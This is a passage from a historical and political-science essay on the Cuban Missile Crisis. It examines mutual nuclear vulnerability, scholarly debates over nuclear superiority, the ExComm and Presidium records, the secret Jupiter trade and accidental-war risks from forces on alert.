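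*Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne's (2017) study of how nuclear rivals see their own vulnerability, uses a definition close to this last threshold. She says two countries typically become mutually vulnerable when neither can guarantee that it would disarm the other under likely conditions of conflict. By that standard, the United States was vulnerable in October 1962. If vulnerability requires unacceptable damage, the answer depends on how Kennedy valued a few American cities, and it is hard to imagine any president accepting their loss to remove the missiles.

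The two countries were probably mutually vulnerable, but mutual assured destruction (MAD) did not yet exist. The Soviet Union could expect to be destroyed in a general war, while the United States had a high chance of suffering terrible damage. American allies were more exposed. Norris estimates that slightly more than 500 Soviet nuclear weapons could have hit targets in Europe, "with catastrophic results". An American president who cared about his allies therefore had more to lose than American cities.

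*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a study of ExComm's reasoning, found that the feasibility of Soviet retaliation was a crucial predictor of American policy choices. This fits the view that a country with a smaller arsenal can still make its rival careful.

### Why a nearly perfect strike may not be good enough

An invented example shows how a country can have an enormous advantage and still expect retaliation. Suppose a country has 40 long-range weapons, close to the number of intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, and its rival launches a surprise attack on them. The attack destroys each weapon with probability *p*, and the fate of one weapon has no bearing on the fate of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

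1 − p⁴⁰

If *p* is 0.9, the attacker would destroy 36 of the 40 weapons on average, but the chance that the other side would have at least one left to fire is about 98.5 per cent. If *p* is 0.99, this chance falls to about 33 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 40, the attacker could fail no more than about once in 4,000 attempts.

Some surviving weapons would fail to launch or miss their targets. If each survivor has only an even chance of hitting a city and *p* is 0.9, the chance that at least one city is hit is still about 87 per cent.

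However, these figures assume that the weapons survive or fail independently, while real forces share weaknesses. Several missiles may depend on the same radar for warning or the same headquarters for orders. If the attacker destroys the headquarters before anyone can send an order, the surviving missiles will not be launched, however many there are.

Suppose the attack has a 50 per cent chance of cutting off the headquarters and making all 40 weapons useless. If it fails, it has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. Each weapon still has a 90 per cent chance of being lost, but the chance that at least one remains usable falls from 98.5 per cent to about 50 per cent.

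The shared weakness makes a first strike much more tempting, but not safe. The average number of usable weapons left is still four, but the attacker now has an even chance of facing no retaliation and an even chance of facing about eight weapons. He also has to guess his chances of destroying the headquarters, and a mistake about that would affect the whole force at once.

The Soviet force in 1962 had some weaknesses of this kind. A surprise attack could have caught all 16 of the slower missiles before their crews were ready. But surprise is harder to achieve during a crisis, when the other side expects an attack, and Kennedy had announced on television that he knew about the missiles in Cuba.

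### Whether the missiles in Cuba changed the balance

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much the missiles in Cuba mattered militarily. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, reports that McNamara thought they altered the strategic balance "not at all", while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed. On 16 October Kennedy suggested it made little difference whether a missile that killed Americans came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away.

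Bernstein points out, however, that Kennedy's speech of 22 October and other official statements implied that the deployment was overturning the nuclear balance. Kennedy's September warnings gave him a political reason to insist that the missiles leave, whatever he thought of their military value.

McNamara was right if he meant that the missiles could not enable the Soviet Union to win a nuclear war. According to Norris, the missiles that arrived in Cuba could reach 38 per cent of American B-52 bases and 8 per cent of the bases for Atlas intercontinental missiles. They could not destroy the bombers already in the air or the submarines. Even after a surprise attack from Cuba, the United States could have destroyed the Soviet Union.

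The Joint Chiefs also had a point, because a missile from Cuba would have taken about 13 minutes to reach Washington, leaving the president and the bomber crews very little time to react. The longer-range missiles, which never arrived in Cuba, could have reached every B-52 base in the United States.

The missiles also made an American first strike harder. In the invented example, if the attacker had a 0.99 probability of destroying each weapon, adding 24 launchers to the original 40 weapons would raise the chance that at least one survived from 33 to 47 per cent. With a probability of 0.9, the chance would hardly change, because at least one weapon was already almost certain to survive. Someone who already expected retaliation could therefore see little difference, while someone who thought the United States might be able to disarm the Soviet Union had more reason to worry.

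### Superiority or shared danger

Even if both countries were vulnerable, American nuclear superiority might still have decided the outcome. The historian Trachtenberg (1985) set out three views of the weapons' role in *The Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The first is that they played no real part, and Kennedy prevailed because he had more conventional forces in the Caribbean. The second is that American nuclear superiority forced Khrushchev to back down. The third is that the two arsenals balanced each other, so both leaders were cautious regardless of the exact numbers.

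Trachtenberg concluded that the strategic balance mattered in the crisis, though he thought this revealed little about basic questions of policy. Part of his evidence was that American forces went on alert while the Soviet Union did not seem to have prepared its strategic forces for war. Khrushchev may have feared that preparing them would provoke an American first strike. If so, American nuclear superiority restrained Khrushchev more than it encouraged Kennedy.

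That evidence now looks less clear. Norris notes that Moscow announced on 23 October that it was raising the readiness of its troops, and on 21 November that its long-range missile forces would return from full combat readiness to normal training. Historians still know little about what these announcements meant in practice. Better evidence that Soviet leaders were thinking about the imbalance comes from General Anatoly Gribkov, who recalled that Khrushchev and his military advisers believed the United States was ahead by about 17 to 1. The real ratio was nearer 12 to 1, but believing it was 17 to 1 would have given Khrushchev even more reason to worry.

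In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), six of Kennedy's former officials, including Rusk and McNamara, took the opposite view. They argued that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor, because nuclear war would already have been an unprecedented catastrophe for both sides. They credited American ships, aircraft and troops near Cuba instead, and wrote that none of them had looked to the nuclear balance for reassurance during the crisis.

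The statement is useful but limited evidence of what these men believed. Rusk (1985), in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas J. Schoenbaum*, said that Bundy took the lead in drafting it and that separate accounts by the six might have varied. Another signatory, Gilpatric, had publicized American nuclear strength in 1961. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official at the time, recalled that Kennedy was told during the crisis that he had at least a four-to-one lead in intercontinental missiles. Kennedy therefore knew about the advantage, even if his advisers did not discuss it to reassure themselves.

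The officials were already expressing this view within months of the crisis. Rodman, in Commentary's *The Missiles of October* (1982), quotes McNamara telling NATO ministers in early 1963 that non-nuclear forces had been the American sword and nuclear forces the shield. But Rodman also points out that the administration was then trying to persuade its European allies to spend more on conventional forces, and the crisis was a convenient argument for doing so. By April 1964 Bundy was writing that "all kinds of military strength were relevant".

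Rodman thought it pointless to ask whether conventional or nuclear superiority had been decisive, since the United States had both. A country losing a conventional fight could in theory escalate to nuclear war, but the Soviets faced annihilation if they did. He also quotes a speech of 12 December 1962 in which Khrushchev answered critics who called the United States a paper tiger by saying that the tiger had "atomic teeth".

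Khrushchev's phrase "atomic teeth" shows that he used American nuclear weapons to justify his retreat, but it does not settle whether he was reacting to American superiority, because he could have said the same of a much smaller arsenal. Showing that superiority mattered would require evidence that he would have held out longer if the two arsenals had been equal. Kennedy's secret concession over Turkey suggests that a large advantage did not make him feel safe enough to refuse a trade.

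### What other crises suggest

Statistical studies try to avoid relying on a single crisis. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, makes the main case that superiority gives a state an advantage. Kroenig assembled 52 cases, each pairing a nuclear-armed state with a nuclear-armed opponent in a crisis, and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to get its way. He argues that war would be terrible for both sides, but the side that expects to suffer less will accept a slightly higher risk of it.

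Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, also political scientists, studied more than 200 threats that countries made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change its behaviour. They found that nuclear-armed countries were no more likely to succeed with such threats than other countries. According to Avey's *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), they conclude more broadly that nuclear weapons and nuclear superiority help countries deter opponents but not compel them, largely because defenders care more about what is at stake.

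Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Kroenig looked at who prevailed in a crisis, so a country could count as a winner by defending what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at compellent threats. Kennedy's demand over Cuba was one, and its success is awkward for their argument, although American conventional strength and Kennedy's concessions could also explain it.

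Neither study can show what happened in October 1962, because there have been few crises between nuclear-armed countries, many of them involved the same two superpowers, and the country with more warheads often had other advantages too. The studies are more useful as a check on easy generalizations. The record of other threats gives reason to doubt that superiority wins crises, even if Cuba alone seems to prove it.

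### Whether stalemate lasts

A more basic objection is that mutual vulnerability is hard to achieve and may not last. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue this in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), using the history of nuclear forces and technical models of attacks on them. They think a country needs an arsenal that no conceivable first strike could destroy. A small, vulnerable arsenal may deter an attack in peacetime, but once a war begins, the other side has a strong reason to destroy it before it can be used.

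By this demanding standard, the Soviet Union did not have a secure deterrent in 1962. Its missiles might have made Kennedy reluctant to start a war, but they would have been an obvious target if fighting had broken out, and so could have made a war more destructive for the Soviet Union. Given this weakness, it makes sense that Khrushchev wanted to put more missiles within range of the United States.

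Brendan Green studied declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations for *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) and found that American leaders kept looking for military advantages long after the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its arsenal. Submarines, missile sites and command systems were not always equally safe, and a new technology could make a previously secure weapon vulnerable. Milne found that neither superpower ever reached a lasting consensus that mutual vulnerability would persist, although the technical basis for it was in place by the early to mid-1960s.

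Like Tannenwald's criticisms, these arguments weaken the thesis's predictions about peacetime more than its account of crises. Leaders who think they may one day escape vulnerability have good reason to build more weapons, but that does not mean they would risk a first strike while still vulnerable. Avey notes that even the critics concede that nuclear weapons have made major wars between nuclear-armed countries less likely.

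Avey argues that the critics' own evidence strengthens one part of the thesis, the fear of losing control. A country that doubts whether its weapons would survive an attack may put them on alert during a crisis, disperse them or give officers more authority to use them. These steps make a mistaken or unauthorized launch more likely. If leaders on both sides recognize this danger, an insecure balance gives them another reason to avoid fighting.

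Lieber and Press doubt that this fear restrains countries much, because countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them. Avey replies that such wars carry less risk of accidental escalation. The nuclear-armed side has no nuclear attack to fear, so it has less need to rush its own forces into readiness, and a false alarm is less likely to cause a launch. He thinks the 1999 Kargil War supports this, because India and Pakistan fought even though both had nuclear weapons, and the location of the fighting and clear communication kept the danger of inadvertent escalation low.

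Green raises the harder problem that if leaders control their forces so poorly that a crisis could turn into war by accident, a war might also start that way in peacetime. Avey answers that the danger varies. In quiet years, leaders often know little about their forces' procedures, but the forces are less active. In a crisis, the forces begin moving and leaders start to learn what could go wrong. He admits that this is still difficult for leaders, who have to recognize that they lack full control while keeping enough of it to stop.

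## What the records show about why Kennedy and Khrushchev settled

Kennedy secretly taped almost all of ExComm's meetings. In Moscow, officials took notes when the Presidium, the small committee that led the Soviet Communist Party, met to discuss Cuba. Historians can use these records to check whether the two leaders settled because they feared nuclear war or for other reasons. Each of the main explanations implies that the records should contain something different.

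| Suppose the main cause was | Soviet records should contain | American records should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual vulnerability | Private fear of nuclear war before Khrushchev offered terms | The same fear, and concessions that Kennedy was strong enough to refuse |
| American nuclear superiority | Fear that the Soviet Union would come off far worse in a nuclear war | Confidence that Khrushchev would have to give in |
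| American conventional strength near Cuba | Fear of losing the island and the Soviet troops on it | Confidence in a blockade or an invasion |
| Politics at home and among allies | Concern about prestige and about Castro | Concern about elections and NATO whenever Kennedy gave ground |

The two leaders' letters are weak evidence of their motives, because each man wanted to influence the other. Khrushchev's remarks to the Presidium are better, although he had to justify himself to his colleagues. His secret orders to the army are better still, since he had little reason to pretend in them. Memoirs and interviews are also subject to hindsight, because everyone knew by then how the crisis had ended.

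### Why Kennedy started with a blockade

In *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, the political scientists Yang Gyu Kim and Félix Martín followed Kennedy and four of his advisers through four meetings between 16 and 20 October. The advisers were Bundy, McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Transcripts exist for the first three meetings and detailed minutes for the fourth.

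Kim and Martín put each man's advice into one of four categories. Rapid escalation meant using force, such as an air strike. Hedging meant using military forces without violence, as leverage in bargaining. Gradual escalation meant non-military measures only, and de-escalation meant accepting the missiles. They then compared two ideas about what makes leaders cautious. If facing a nuclear-armed opponent is enough, the five men should have avoided violent options from the start. If caution also requires an opponent who can retaliate, they should have considered an attack before the missiles in Cuba were usable and become more careful afterward.

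The second idea fitted the discussions better. On the evening of 16 October, intelligence officials reported that Cuba might have 16 to 24 missiles, that they would not be ready for about two weeks, and that even rifle fire could damage them. McNamara supported a large air strike, which he thought would take around 700 sorties a day. Two days later he and Rusk still wanted a large attack, and much of the argument was about how large it should be and whether to warn Khrushchev first. On 20 October the CIA estimated that about eight missiles were ready to fire, and McNamara switched his support to the blockade.

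At the first meeting of Kennedy's advisers, McNamara said that an air strike made sense only if the missiles were not yet operational, because the Americans did not know "what kinds of control" the Soviets had over the warheads. An officer in Cuba who came under attack might fire without asking Moscow. McNamara's concern was closer to Schelling's fear of losing control than to a fear that Khrushchev would deliberately start a nuclear war.

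Bundy heard the same news on 20 October and moved in the opposite direction. He had earlier shown interest in a limited strike and in trading missiles, but now wanted a large air strike, which he hoped the Soviets would find difficult to reverse. Taylor had wanted a surprise attack throughout. He admitted it could never be certain to destroy every missile, but he expected the Soviets to reply only with "some conventional bombing".

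Rusk's argument is even harder to reconcile with the view that shared danger always restrains leaders. He did not expect the Soviets to use nuclear weapons after an American air strike, because that would start a general nuclear war. The prospect of mutual destruction therefore made a conventional attack look safer to him, much as Snyder's stability-instability paradox would suggest.

Kim and Martín conclude that feasible Soviet retaliation predicts the five men's choices better than the mere possession of nuclear weapons does. That is convincing for McNamara, but to explain Bundy's and Taylor's choices they have to rely on what each man expected the Soviets to do. It is not very surprising that people who expected no nuclear retaliation were more willing to attack.

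Kim and Martín present the result as evidence against the nuclear revolution thesis. But Jervis's theory requires both sides to have a second-strike capability, not just nuclear weapons, so McNamara's change of mind fits it reasonably well. Kim and Martín also assume that mutual assured destruction already existed. If it had, and the advisers had believed in it, eight working missiles in Cuba should have made little difference, because the Soviets could have destroyed the United States from their own territory.

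Kim and Martín's categories also have problems. They classify Kennedy's final decision as hedging, because a blockade uses ships without firing on anyone, but they describe McNamara's support for the same blockade as gradual escalation. They also treat Kennedy as a consistent hedger, although on 16 October he said, "We're going to take out these missiles," and on the 18th he was still considering a limited air strike. He seems to have changed his mind more than their categories suggest.

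News of the working missiles was also only one reason to prefer a blockade. McNamara argued that a blockade would cause less trouble with allies and avoid a surprise attack, which he considered contrary to American tradition. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had already compared such an attack to Pearl Harbor. The study stops on 20 October, eight days before the settlement, so it helps explain why Kennedy did not begin by bombing Cuba but not why he later agreed to a trade.

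### The promise about the missiles in Turkey

On 18 October, Kennedy raised the possibility of trading the missiles in Turkey, but he was not yet ready to offer much. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, before announcing the blockade he rejected suggestions from Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, to hold a summit meeting, make Cuba neutral, or give back the American naval base at Guantánamo.

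By 27 October Kennedy was much keener to bargain. Taylor told the other chiefs that day that the president was "seized with the idea" of trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba and felt he had little time left. These remarks come from the Joint Chiefs' notes, in a National Security Archive notice reposted by the blog Diplomatizzando. Taylor preferred an attack and was speaking privately to other officers, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Kennedy's worry.

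That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* reports that Kennedy warned that the situation might get out of control, "with irreversible consequences". He offered to end the blockade and give assurances about Cuba if work on the missile bases stopped. A translator's note in the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) adds that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey after the Soviets had dismantled theirs, provided that the Soviet leaders never revealed the promise or put it in writing.

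Robert Kennedy might have exaggerated the danger to get a quick answer. The promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey is better evidence of fear than his warning, because it was a concession by the president. According to Bernstein, there were 15 Jupiters in Turkey, and only about half of the president's top advisers knew that he had agreed to remove them. Vice President Lyndon Johnson did not know even after he became president. When Khrushchev later sent a message that mentioned the arrangement, Robert Kennedy refused to accept it.

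This secrecy shows how strongly politics influenced the settlement, as it had influenced the demand that started the public crisis. Bernstein notes that McNamara first saw the missiles as a domestic political threat to the administration. In a letter of 25 October, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Letters* (1962), Kennedy again based his case on the warnings he had given in September.

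Domestic politics and NATO explain Kennedy's demand that the Soviet missiles leave Cuba better than they explain his concession on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Giving up the Jupiters under Soviet pressure could have embarrassed him before the November elections and alarmed the Turks, which is why he hid the concession. Secrecy reduced these risks but didn't remove them, since the Soviets could have published the offer. The political scientists Lebow and Stein (1995) write in *Deterrence and the Cold War* that on the night of 27 October Kennedy was willing to consider making the concession in public. If he had mainly wanted to protect his reputation, he would probably have refused. His willingness also counts against the idea that American nuclear or conventional superiority made him confident of getting his way.

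The kind of war Kennedy feared is less clear. Lebow and Stein report that McNamara later said Kennedy had worried mainly about a conventional war with the Soviet Union. Other members of ExComm disagreed and recalled having nuclear war in the back of their minds. McNamara also admitted that he "didn't know how we would stop the chain of military escalation once it began". Mueller could use McNamara's first statement to argue that nuclear weapons were unnecessary for restraint. The second makes that argument less plausible, since a fight over Cuba was alarming largely because it might escalate.

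### How Khrushchev learned to fear nuclear war

*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) uses Soviet archives to trace Khrushchev's fear of nuclear war back to 1954, eight years before the crisis. Soviet doctrine at the time held that capitalism would naturally lead to another great war, and many communists assumed that this war would destroy capitalism. But in March 1954 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that a nuclear war could mean the "destruction of world civilization".

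Khrushchev, Malenkov's rival, disliked the speech. On 1 April he received an article by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist behind the Soviet atomic bomb, who argued that massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the warring countries. When Khrushchev called him for an explanation, Kurchatov said the article understated the danger. Khrushchev still used the speech against Malenkov. When party leaders forced Malenkov out in January 1955, they cited his remarks as evidence of insufficient loyalty to the working class.

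Within about a year, Khrushchev had come to share Malenkov's view. In November 1955 the Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb, which destroyed practically everything within five kilometres even though they had deliberately reduced its power. In February 1956 Khrushchev told a party congress that the two blocs could coexist peacefully, and that the only alternative was the most destructive war in history. He later recalled that after learning about nuclear weapons he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". His account is flattering to him, but it is consistent with the documents from 1954 to 1956.

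Khrushchev also understood that a country could be vulnerable without facing complete destruction. In February 1960 he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that his General Staff thought the Soviet Union would need 300 intercontinental missiles to destroy the United States. It had far fewer. But Craig and Radchenko say that he returned from his 1959 visit to the United States convinced that President Eisenhower would find even one nuclear explosion in an American city unacceptable.

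At first this made Khrushchev more willing to make threats. In 1956 he hinted at an attack on Britain and France over their invasion of Egypt, and he wrongly believed the threat had made them withdraw. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. He put the chance of a general war over the city at about 5 per cent, which he was apparently prepared to accept. Then he backed away, telling the British prime minister that the deadline had "no particular significance". He renewed the ultimatum in 1961 but built the Berlin Wall rather than carry it out.

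### The Presidium's decisions, 22 to 28 October

The Presidium met on the evening of 22 October, knowing that Kennedy was about to speak but not what he would say. In the translated notes, published as the National Security Archive's *Protocol No. 60* (1962), Khrushchev said that the Soviets had wanted to "intimidate and restrain the USA" and did not want a war. The "tragic thing", he said, was that the Americans could attack and the Soviets would respond, which "could escalate into a large-scale war".

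But the men at the meeting did not immediately rule out using nuclear weapons. One proposal was to let Soviet troops in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an American landing while holding back the missiles that could reach the United States. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, wanted to wait until one in the morning before sending instructions, to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons.

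The order sent at 11.30 that night was more cautious. It went to General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, code-named Pavlov. Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, told him to repel a landing with the Cuban army and all Soviet units, but not to use the missiles under General Statsenko or "Beloborodov's cargo", the nuclear warheads. In September, Malinovsky had declined to sign a written order giving Pliev more freedom. As a result, according to *Warsaw Pact*, an article on Soviet nuclear procedures, Pliev had no independent authority to use nuclear weapons during the crisis.

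Moscow repeated the ban in clearer terms on the afternoon of 27 October, when Malinovsky, in a second *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (1962), "categorically" prohibited Pliev from using nuclear weapons carried by missiles or aircraft without orders from Moscow. Craig and Radchenko date a similar warning to 25 October. They also point out that these orders defeated the deployment's supposed purpose of defending Cuba at all costs. The telegrams are strong evidence that Khrushchev wanted to prevent nuclear war, because Kennedy was not meant to see them and Khrushchev could not have hoped to impress him with them.

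Khrushchev's public position was very different at first. HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1962) shows that on 23 October he accused Kennedy of "naked interference" in Cuban affairs and of aggression against the Soviet Union. Yet the Presidium had already decided to turn back ships that had not reached Cuba. On 25 October Malinovsky told Pliev to prepare to return the warheads for the longer-range missiles.

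The same day, Khrushchev told the Presidium that the Soviets might have to dismantle the missiles already in Cuba, and that he wanted an American promise not to attack Cuba in exchange. In the fuller notes of the meeting, the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), he said this would not be a capitulation, "Because if we fire, they will also fire." He added, "The future depends not on Cuba but on our country." A second official's shorter notes, the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), include the bargain but not the remark about firing.

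The remark is probably the best evidence that mutual vulnerability influenced Khrushchev, because he made it in private, before he offered Kennedy terms. He said the Soviet Union could strike the United States from its own territory, and did not mention that it had far fewer weapons. He may have been reassuring his colleagues, though, and a leader who is retreating has good reason to describe the danger as mutual. He also told them that the Americans would not attack Cuba, so he feared an immediate attack less than what would happen if both sides let the situation reach "the boiling point".

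By 27 October Khrushchev was more confident. According to the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he thought the Americans had reconsidered attacking Cuba, though he could not guarantee it. He raised his demands, saying that if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious". He left Pakistan out of the letter he sent that day. Jervis and Schelling would expect a leader to bargain harder when he thinks the risk has fallen, whereas a leader concerned only with escaping the crisis would not have asked for more.

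On 28 October Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms. In the Wilson Center notes for that day, he first mentions an order to strike back if the Americans attack, and then says, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." The notes list Dobrynin's report on Robert Kennedy's promise about Turkey only later in the session. This supports Craig and Radchenko's view that Khrushchev was willing to settle without that promise, although the notes are very short and may not follow the exact order of events. If they are right, the promise is better evidence of Kennedy's fear than of Khrushchev's reasons for withdrawing.

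Khrushchev explained his haste two days later to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný. According to the Wilson Center record, he said that the missiles had provoked the Americans too much, that the Soviet leaders could not be certain what the Americans would do, and that "It was necessary to act quickly." The destruction of the U-2 may also have alarmed him, and on 28 October Malinovsky told Pliev that he had been "too hasty" in shooting it down. Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on the radio, against normal diplomatic practice, because he feared that delay could lead to war. His ally Castro learned about the deal from the broadcast.

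### Castro's appeal for a first strike

On the night of 26–27 October, Castro, expecting an American invasion, wrote to Khrushchev. He urged the Soviets to use their nuclear weapons first if the invasion came, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be". Khrushchev told Novotný on 30 October that the Soviet leaders had been "completely aghast" at the idea, according to the Wilson Center record.

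Khrushchev's explanation to Novotný, which Craig and Radchenko quote, came close to defining a second-strike capability. He said that a first strike could no longer knock an opponent out, and that "There can always be a counter-strike, which can be devastating". He thought only someone ignorant of nuclear war or blinded by revolutionary passion could talk as Castro did.

Craig and Radchenko quote Khrushchev asking whether the proposal in Castro's letter was "temporary madness or the absence of brains". He may instead have been describing criticism of the settlement, because in the Wilson Center translation of the dictation they cite, similar words follow a remark about the acceptance of terms. His conversation with Novotný is better evidence of what he thought of the letter, but it took place two days after the crisis, when he wanted an ally to see his retreat as sensible.

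### Restraint only when war is close

Craig and Radchenko use this history to defend a narrower version of the nuclear revolution thesis. They accept that leaders build more weapons than they need, approve plans for fighting nuclear wars, and start dangerous crises. Khrushchev did all three. In their view, the nuclear revolution is leaders' determination to avoid nuclear war once it becomes a real possibility, whatever they said or planned beforehand. They quote Waltz's suggestion that leaders then ask themselves, "how do we get out of this mess without nuclear weapons exploding?"

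This version avoids Lieber and Press's main objection, which concerns arms races and war plans. It also gives up Jervis's predictions about peacetime, since Craig and Radchenko's argument is consistent with many crises and very large arsenals, as long as leaders stop in time.

The claim that leaders were determined to avoid nuclear war when it became possible risks being too easy to confirm. No two countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so anyone can describe the end of every nuclear crisis as leaders stepping back. Craig and Radchenko ask their critics to show that leaders lacked this determination. That puts too much of the burden on the critics, who cannot easily prove what was not in someone's mind.

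The October records are a better test of the thesis because they could have contradicted it. Khrushchev restricted Pliev's authority to use nuclear weapons on the first evening, and three days later he gave the risk of a nuclear exchange as a reason for compromise. The records would have counted against the thesis if he had left Pliev free to use the weapons, or had told the Presidium that he was giving way because Kennedy had more of them. His increased demands on 27 October fit the thesis less well, though he was still bargaining over terms and did not loosen the ban on nuclear weapons.

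### Was it only because there were two superpowers?

The crisis also allows a comparison between Jervis's theory and Waltz's earlier argument that a world with two superpowers is stable in itself. If Jervis is right, Kennedy should have become more cautious as he thought about nuclear retaliation. If Waltz's earlier argument is right, the superpowers should have been able to deal with each other without worrying much about their allies, because neither needed them for its own security.

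Jervis's account fits the records better. Kennedy was angry when he first learned about the missiles and was ready to attack them, but he came to favour the blockade, partly because an attack might lead to a nuclear exchange. Both governments also worried about their allies. Kennedy even made his agreement with Khrushchev more fragile by insisting that the part about the missiles in Turkey, a relatively minor ally, stay secret.

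This is fairly weak evidence against Waltz, however, because a superpower can care what its allies think without depending on them to survive. Khrushchev settled without consulting Castro, much as Waltz would have expected. The two theories are also compatible, since there could be two superpowers whose leaders also feared nuclear war.

### Why the same fear did not stop Khrushchev in May

If Khrushchev had feared nuclear war since the 1950s, his decision to send the missiles needs explaining. Lebow and Stein argue that before the crisis he was confident that even the small Soviet arsenal would deter Kennedy from attacking. In their account, the danger of nuclear war encouraged him to send the missiles because he expected Kennedy to fear it too.

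American attempts at deterrence also gave Khrushchev reasons to send missiles to Cuba. Soviet officials told Lebow and Stein that the American build-up, the missiles in Turkey and public claims of nuclear superiority had made them feel less secure. Lebow and Stein think these attempts to use the risk of war for political advantage helped cause the crisis, while the fact that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe helped end it.

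The Presidium's notes for 22 October suggest that Khrushchev had also expected to avoid a confrontation until he was ready. He regretted that the Soviets had not brought everything they wanted to Cuba or published their treaty with Castro. In terms of the earlier example, he had probably thought in May that *p*, the risk of war, was very small. By late October he thought it was larger, although the loss a war would cause had hardly changed. This supports the claim that fear ended the crisis, but it means that mutual vulnerability does little to restrain a leader who thinks his actions are unlikely to lead to war.

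### Whether American troops and ships were enough

McNamara and his colleagues later credited the settlement to American conventional strength near Cuba. Soviet records offer some support for this. On 22 October the Presidium concluded that the Americans were preparing to attack the island. Khrushchev told Novotný afterwards that some of the missiles stood on the ground, where a blast could destroy them, and that he had worried about the Soviet officers and technicians there.

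Khrushchev does not seem to have feared mainly for Cuba. He first suggested dismantling the missiles on 25 October, at a meeting where he said that the Americans would not attack. Three days earlier, he had described the danger of an attack as the danger of a large-scale war, so losing the island was only part of what he feared.

American conventional strength and the danger of nuclear war probably both pushed Khrushchev to settle. He had forbidden Pliev to use nuclear weapons, so Soviet troops in Cuba would have had to face a much stronger American force without them. If they began to lose, Khrushchev would have had to choose between accepting defeat and starting the nuclear war he wanted to avoid. American ships and troops could therefore put pressure on him without anyone mentioning nuclear weapons. The records cannot show that he would have held out if nuclear weapons had not existed,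 because he might still have decided that Cuba was not worth a war so far from home.

### Whether the fear is hindsight

A serious problem with the American interviews is that people who have survived a crisis may remember being more frightened, or more prudent, than they were. McNamara concluded decades later that nobody can manage such crises, but Bernstein found that ExComm usually assumed at the time that it could manage this one. McNamara did ask on the first day who controlled the warheads, which shows that some of the concern was genuine, but not that his colleagues shared it.

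In 1995, Lebow and Stein found no evidence that either leader had thought through how a war might develop, and they called the fear of war "strong but diffuse". Russian editors later published the Presidium's notes, and those for 22 October describe several ways a war might develop, including the use of short-range nuclear weapons after an American landing. Khrushchev and his colleagues had therefore thought about how a war might begin in more detail than Lebow and Stein could know.

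Khrushchev described the danger in dramatic terms both during the crisis and after it. On 26 October, two days before the settlement, he told Iran's deputy foreign minister that a clash between the powers would be "a mutual calamity". People wish each other goodnight when they part, he said, but there was little chance of a good night "when we are sleeping on a powder keg". Once the crisis was over, he told Novotný that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022).

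## How nuclear forces on alert raised the risk of accidental war

Much of the danger in October 1962 came from what Soviet and American forces might do by mistake, even though neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy ordered anyone to start a war.

To keep a second-strike capability, armed services disperse their weapons, keep them ready and shorten their response time. Each measure also creates new ways for things to go wrong.

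Spreading weapons over many bases, aircraft and submarines makes them hard to destroy, but it also puts them in more people's hands, often far from the capital and sometimes out of radio contact. Nobody can fire a warhead by mistake while it is locked in a depot, but it is also of little use after a surprise attack, so making forces ready means removing such barriers. Preparing to launch quickly also leaves less time to check a warning. An officer who saw a missile from Cuba on radar would have had at most about 13 minutes to work out whether it was real.

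Governments want nuclear weapons to work whenever a leader orders their use, and never otherwise. Putting nuclear forces on alert makes the weapons more likely to work when ordered, but also more likely to be used without an order.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in the 1980s from his study of nuclear power plants and other hazardous technologies. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to another so quickly that people have little chance to step in.

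A false alarm on the morning of 28 October illustrates the risk. At an American radar station, someone ran a test tape that simulated a missile attack just as a satellite appeared near Cuba. The two events, each harmless alone, together looked like a missile on its way to Florida, and the station reported an attack. Officers realised what had happened only after the expected explosion did not occur.

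Safety measures can themselves cause false alarms. The American military had warned its bases to look out for Soviet saboteurs, and on 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The shooting set off an alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where the signal meant that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

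High reliability theorists think organizations can prevent serious accidents even with dangerous technology if their leaders put safety first, pay for backups, train people thoroughly and learn from mistakes. Their usual example is the American aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets in quick succession with few disasters.

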